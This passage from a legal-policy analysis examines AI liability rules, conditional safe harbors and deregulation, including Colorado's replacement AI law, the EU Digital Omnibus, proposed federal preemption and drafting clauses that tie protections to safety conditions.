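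A mandate also puts the cost of compliance on the developer. SB 3444 would have encouraged companies to publish two documents by taking away victims' claims against the companies. In the factory example, the owners would have borne $1.2 billion of damage to give the developer a reason to write a plan. The owners could still have sued a business that carelessly deployed the agent, because the bill protected only the developer, but that business might be small and unable to fix the underlying model. Legislators who want to pay developers for safety work can use public money, which would spread the cost across all taxpayers.

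But keeping liability in force helps only if victims can use it. They rarely know how a developer trained or tested its model, and the developer holds the documents that would prove negligence. SB 315's audits may reveal some of this evidence, but the published reports will contain redactions. The law does nothing else to help victims prove negligence.

### Strict liability and combined designs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants to remove the need for that proof. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

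The proposal is almost the reverse of SB 3444. It would make even a careful developer pay in full for a billion-dollar disaster covered by both bills, whereas under SB 3444 a careless developer with the right documents would owe nothing. Developers couldn't defend themselves by showing that their model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies that build on their models. A developer that let the public download its model weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and would keep their claims under existing law.

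The institute argues that frontier AI resembles blasting or storing explosives, for which American law already imposes strict liability. The comparison is strongest for a developer that can refuse to release a dangerous model. It is weaker when a criminal uses a model in a way that no known safeguard could have stopped, because the developer would be liable for harm it could have prevented only by staying out of the market. Strict liability may still be right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it could also keep some valuable products from the public.

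Strict liability would help most if lack of proof is the main reason victims go uncompensated. In the earlier example, raising the share of harm that victims recovered from 30% to 90% moved the developer from no care to extra care. If victims recover only 30% because that is all the developer can pay, the model bill changes nothing. A requirement to carry insurance would be a natural addition to the bill, but the institute's summary does not include one.

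Legislators could also combine strict liability with a limited safe harbor, in which developers that pass a demanding independent audit would face negligence claims instead. A full shield for meeting an ordinary standard would undo much of the benefit of strict liability. With the limited version, a developer with good safeguards would have some protection from ruinous claims over accidents it couldn't reasonably have prevented, and victims of a careless developer could still recover damages. SB 315's audits would not be demanding enough, because they mainly check whether a company has followed a framework it wrote for itself.

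## How deregulation separates the benefit from the condition

A legislature that has passed a conditional safe harbor can later change the protection, the safety practice it depends on, or the lawsuits and fines that make it worth having. Courts and regulators can sometimes do the same. Changing only one of the three may remove companies' reason to follow the safety practice, even though nobody voted to discourage it.

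### Four ways to break the link

In the worked example, a full shield made it worthwhile for a developer to spend $10 million on standard care if victims would otherwise recover more than a quarter of their losses (λ above 0.25). A later change in the law can remove this incentive in four ways.

| Change | What remains | Who loses a reason to act safely |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the protection | A benefit with no condition | Companies that met the condition to earn it |
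| The baseline exposure disappears | A safe harbor that nobody needs | Every company that the lawsuits or fines had influenced, including those that never used the safe harbor |
| The condition or its checking gets weaker | The same benefit for less work | Companies that would have met the stricter condition |
| The protection ends but the duties stay | Duties backed by penalties | Companies that looked for and reported their own violations |

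If the legislature gives every developer the shield, nobody has to spend anything to get it. Developers that were taking standard care stop doing so, and their risk of an accident doubles. Those that had ignored the shield change nothing, because they were already taking no care.

Removing the liability developers face without the safe harbor can do the same damage less visibly. Suppose a series of court reforms gradually reduces the share of harm that victims recover. At 100%, 60% and 30%, the developer still wants the shield and takes standard care, but at 20% it stops. A legislature that checked after each reform would see no effect until the last one. The Supreme Court's decision in the Cox case was a change of this kind, since it left internet providers with the same copyright safe harbor but greatly reduced the liability they would face without it.

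Weakening a safe harbor's condition leads more developers to accept it. If a developer can qualify with $1 million of paperwork and no actual care, it will accept whenever it would otherwise expect to pay more than $1 million of the $40 million in expected harm (λ above 0.025). The developers that accept then take no care, and the people they harm lose their claims. Much the same happens if the statute keeps its strict wording but the agency that checks compliance loses its inspectors.

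Ending the protection while keeping the duties has mixed effects. Suppose the law requires standard care and shields companies that take it from liability. If the legislature removes the shield, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will go back to taking more than standard care. But a company that would have reported its own violation in exchange for a reduced fine may stay silent if it would have to pay the full fine. If the safety practice was voluntary, as under the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, no duty remains when the protection ends.

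### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's legislature simultaneously removed a duty and the defenses attached to it. The governor created a working group in October 2025 to revise the state's 2024 AI law. The group released a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have the 2024 law declared unconstitutional, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

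The new law drops the duty to use reasonable care against discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the compulsory risk management programs. It also drops the presumption of reasonable care and the affirmative defense.

Most of the duties that replace them concern disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to tell their business customers about a product's intended uses, training data and known limitations. A company that uses the product to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home must tell the people affected. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the product played. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation,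 according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes a cure period as the replacement for the old defense. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before the state can sue, even if it didn't find the problem itself or follow any framework. The attorney general can skip the cure period for companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Colorado therefore kept part of the benefit without the condition. But companies need that protection less than before, because the attorney general can no longer use this law to sue them for failing to take reasonable care against discrimination.

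The employer in the earlier example, whose hiring software ranked applicants with limited English too low, now has less reason to look for the fault. The 2024 law would have required it to assess the software every year and rewarded it for finding and fixing problems. The new law does neither, but it also removes the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general, which had been a reason not to look.

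Rejected applicants can still sue under older civil rights laws, and the new law specifies that complying with it is no defense to such claims. An applicant who learns that software influenced the decision may find it easier to sue. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. That seems plausible for employers that expect lawsuits, but employers whose rejected applicants rarely sue have lost the most incentive to test their software.

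One small conditional benefit remains. The law generally voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination, but a developer may still use such a contract if it supplied the required documentation and its customer used the product in an unintended way. This benefit adds little, because another clause already exempts developers from liability under that section for unintended uses, whether or not they documented anything.

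The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU also set out to simplify its AI rules, but its legislators kept more of the conditions than the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament approved an amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27.

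| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using sensitive data to find bias | Open to companies that build or use any AI system, where "necessary" | Open to the same companies, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 | Start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
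| Sandboxes | Adds an optional EU-level sandbox | Adds the same sandbox, and gives countries until August 2027 to open theirs |
| Listed systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Simpler registration |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must take steps to support it |

The 2024 AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system could not rely on that permission to check whether the system treated ethnic groups differently. Now it can, under the same safeguards. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep the "strictly necessary" test. The change extended the permission with its conditions attached, and it could improve safety because more companies can look for bias.

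The delay to the high-risk duties separates the benefit from the condition for a while. Until the duties begin, nobody can be fined for breaking them, so a sandbox's protection from those fines has little immediate value. The presumption of compliance for following a technical standard also has little immediate value. Companies that would have acted early to get these benefits can wait.

Some of the effect will be permanent. A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling it afterward without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A supplier of hiring software therefore has a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid redesigning the product, even if a redesign would make it safer.

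The final law also makes it easier to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The 2024 Act allowed this only for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. The new law adds AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For another group of products, including aircraft and machinery, the Commission had suggested voluntary agreements with national governments. Under the final law, each country may adopt its own framework, which must require an agreed testing plan and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies may have less reason to join a sandbox if they can test elsewhere, but they must still meet conditions when they do.

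The same law created a new duty with built-in protection for providers. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that produce child abuse images or realistic, non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. If a system isn't intended to produce such images, the ban applies only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A provider with such safeguards therefore doesn't break the law just because a determined user gets around them.

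### Personal data and the withdrawn directive

The rules on training AI with personal data are in a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute. WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* explains that this proposal would let developers train on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require people's consent. It would also relax the ban on using sensitive data to train and run AI models, under certain conditions.

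A developer with that option would have less need for the sandbox permission to reuse personal data, which requires supervision and a public-interest purpose. The omnibus on AI did not make these changes. As of July 2026, the separate proposal still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

Kierans and colleagues note that the EU also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, a court could also have presumed that the harm was caused by a company's breach of its duty of care, which the directive defined as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law."

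Duties in the AI Act could have met that definition, so a company that neglected them might have found it harder to defend itself in court. Nobody lost an existing right when the EU dropped the directive, and victims can still sue under national law and the EU's rules on defective products. But companies have less to fear from private lawsuits than they would have under the directive, so meeting the AI Act's duties is worth less to them.

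### Federal preemption of state laws

In the United States, Congress could break the link between legal protection and safety practices in many states at once by preempting state law (overriding it with federal law). If it preempted Texas's AI law, for instance, companies would no longer need that law's defense for those that discover their own violations. If it also preempted state negligence law, AI developers would have much less reason to want any liability shield. The effect on safety would depend on what Congress put in place of the state duties.

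| Measure | State duties it would remove | Federal duty in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | State regulation of AI, for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, though it seeks to limit state AI laws | None directly |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Some that conflict with the federal rules | Duties of care, product liability and compulsory evaluations |
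| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | A duty of care against catastrophic risks |

The moratorium, which the House passed but Congress never enacted, is the clearest example of preemption without safety conditions. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats it as the high point of a movement to sacrifice regulation for speed.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and singled out Colorado's, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration also joined xAI's lawsuit. A victory would have removed Colorado's duties without creating federal ones. Colorado's working group on revising the law was already two months old when the order was issued, but the lawsuit may have pressured legislators to finish the revision.

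Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, released on March 18, would expose AI companies to greater liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would let people sue developers for negligence and under strict liability. Developers of advanced AI could also be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing federal evaluations.

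The draft would override some conflicting state laws, but it would preserve "generally applicable law", including ordinary negligence law, and let states adopt stronger protections in some areas. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years, ending a protection that never depended on safety. If a bill like this passed, a conditional shield would become more valuable to developers, and legislators could ask for more in return.

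The Senate draft reported in September is harder to judge because its text had not been published. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

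Replacing the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois with a federal duty could be a fair exchange and might improve safety, since none of those laws lets a state block a model in advance. But a federal duty that covers only catastrophes would not replace Colorado's requirement that rejected job applicants get an explanation, or Utah's rules for mental health chatbots. If the bill overrode those too, people in those states would lose protection and get nothing comparable in return.

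Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so the states were still free to set and enforce their own duties.

### The case for deregulation

Some conditions should be removed. If a statute makes protection depend on a particular test, companies have to keep using that test even after researchers find a better one, or risk losing the protection. Colorado's 2024 defense reduced this problem by referring to the latest version of NIST's framework, but that means companies have to keep up with changes they can't predict.

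Paperwork also burdens small companies more. A compliance program that costs $500,000 a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in annual sales, but 10% at one with $5 million. If small companies leave the market, customers may have to depend on a few large suppliers. In its final law, the EU acknowledges that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and it lets small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones file simpler technical documents.

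Conditions can also block useful safety work, as the old limit on sensitive data did for the bank in the earlier example. Some permissions may be safe without supervision. A researcher who questions a chatbot to check for political bias is unlikely to hurt anyone, and if something did go wrong, the company could identify the account responsible. Supervision is easier to justify where the harm would be serious or hard to reverse, as with models that can produce child abuse images.

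Repealing a bad safe harbor can even increase care, for example if it was a full liability shield that had led some developers to give up extra care.

### Deregulation as a race between countries

Governments also defend deregulation as a way to stay ahead of rivals, especially in the contest between the United States and China. Abiri concludes that deregulation fails even as a national security policy.

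Suppose two countries can each gain 3 points of security by dropping their AI safety rules, but each time one does, accidents and misuse become more likely everywhere, which lowers each country's security by 2 points. Each country comes out 1 point ahead by deregulating, whatever the other does. If both deregulate, each gains 3 points and loses 4, so both end up 1 point worse off than if neither had. Abiri calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation."

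Abiri goes further and disputes the 3-point gain itself. The gain would depend on a lasting technological lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It would also depend on regulation slowing companies down substantially, but Abiri finds that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Finally, the extra speed would have to make a country safer overall, but Abiri argues that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. If the gain is close to zero, a country that deregulates loses even if its rival keeps its regulations.

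The evidence on the lead is the weakest part of the argument. A small gap on benchmarks can still matter if a few months' advantage lets a country build better systems sooner or find security flaws first. Rapid spread can also be used against the argument, because American safety conditions don't bind a foreign developer that has caught up. Abiri's best reply is that some safeguards work no matter who built the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI system helped design them.

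The argument is strongest against dropping safety duties to win a race. It is much weaker against simpler forms for small companies or a new permission to test for bias, because those changes can make oversight cheaper without removing it.

### Clauses that keep the two together

Drafters can make it harder to accidentally separate a benefit from its condition. The most direct way is a clause that ends the benefit if the condition stops applying. For example, a liability shield might have no effect for any model released while the audit requirement is not in force, whether because the legislature repealed the requirement, a court struck it down or Congress preempted it.

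A clause that ends a safe harbor if its conditions are struck down matters because American courts often invalidate one part of a statute and leave the rest standing. Suppose a state shields developers that publish detailed safety reports, and a court rules that compelling those reports violates freedom of speech. Without the clause, developers could argue that they keep the shield and no longer have to publish anything. With it, victims would get their claims back.

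The clause needs a rule for companies that relied on the protection. A developer that passed its audit and released a model in March should not lose its protection retroactively because a court struck down the audit requirement in June. The legislature could let the developer keep its protection for harm that occurs before a fixed date, say 12 months after the ruling. That would give the developer time to buy insurance, improve the model or withdraw it.

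A similar rule can make preemption safer. Congress could provide that a state duty ends only when a federal duty covering the same harm takes effect. A federal rule on catastrophic risks would then replace state rules on those risks but leave state rules on hiring software in place.

The EU's omnibus lets the Commission relax certain AI Act duties for a product only where other EU law provides equal or better protection. It also moved most AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act, but it requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law, and those must apply by August 2028.

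An expiry date can force legislators to reconsider a benefit. Colorado's cure period ends on January 1, 2030, while the duties continue. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must report how many cure periods the state offered and how many companies did not use them successfully. The reporting requirement expires with the cure period, so legislators can count on only two reports before they decide whether to renew the cure period.

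None of these clauses prevents companies' legal exposure without the protection from shrinking, or the regulator from quietly ceasing to check compliance. A legislature could address the first problem by requiring a regular review of whether companies still claim the protection, and by making the safety practice compulsory if they no longer need it. It could address the second by suspending the protection in any year when the agency completes fewer than a set number of inspections. A later legislature can repeal any of these safeguards, but it would have to do so openly.
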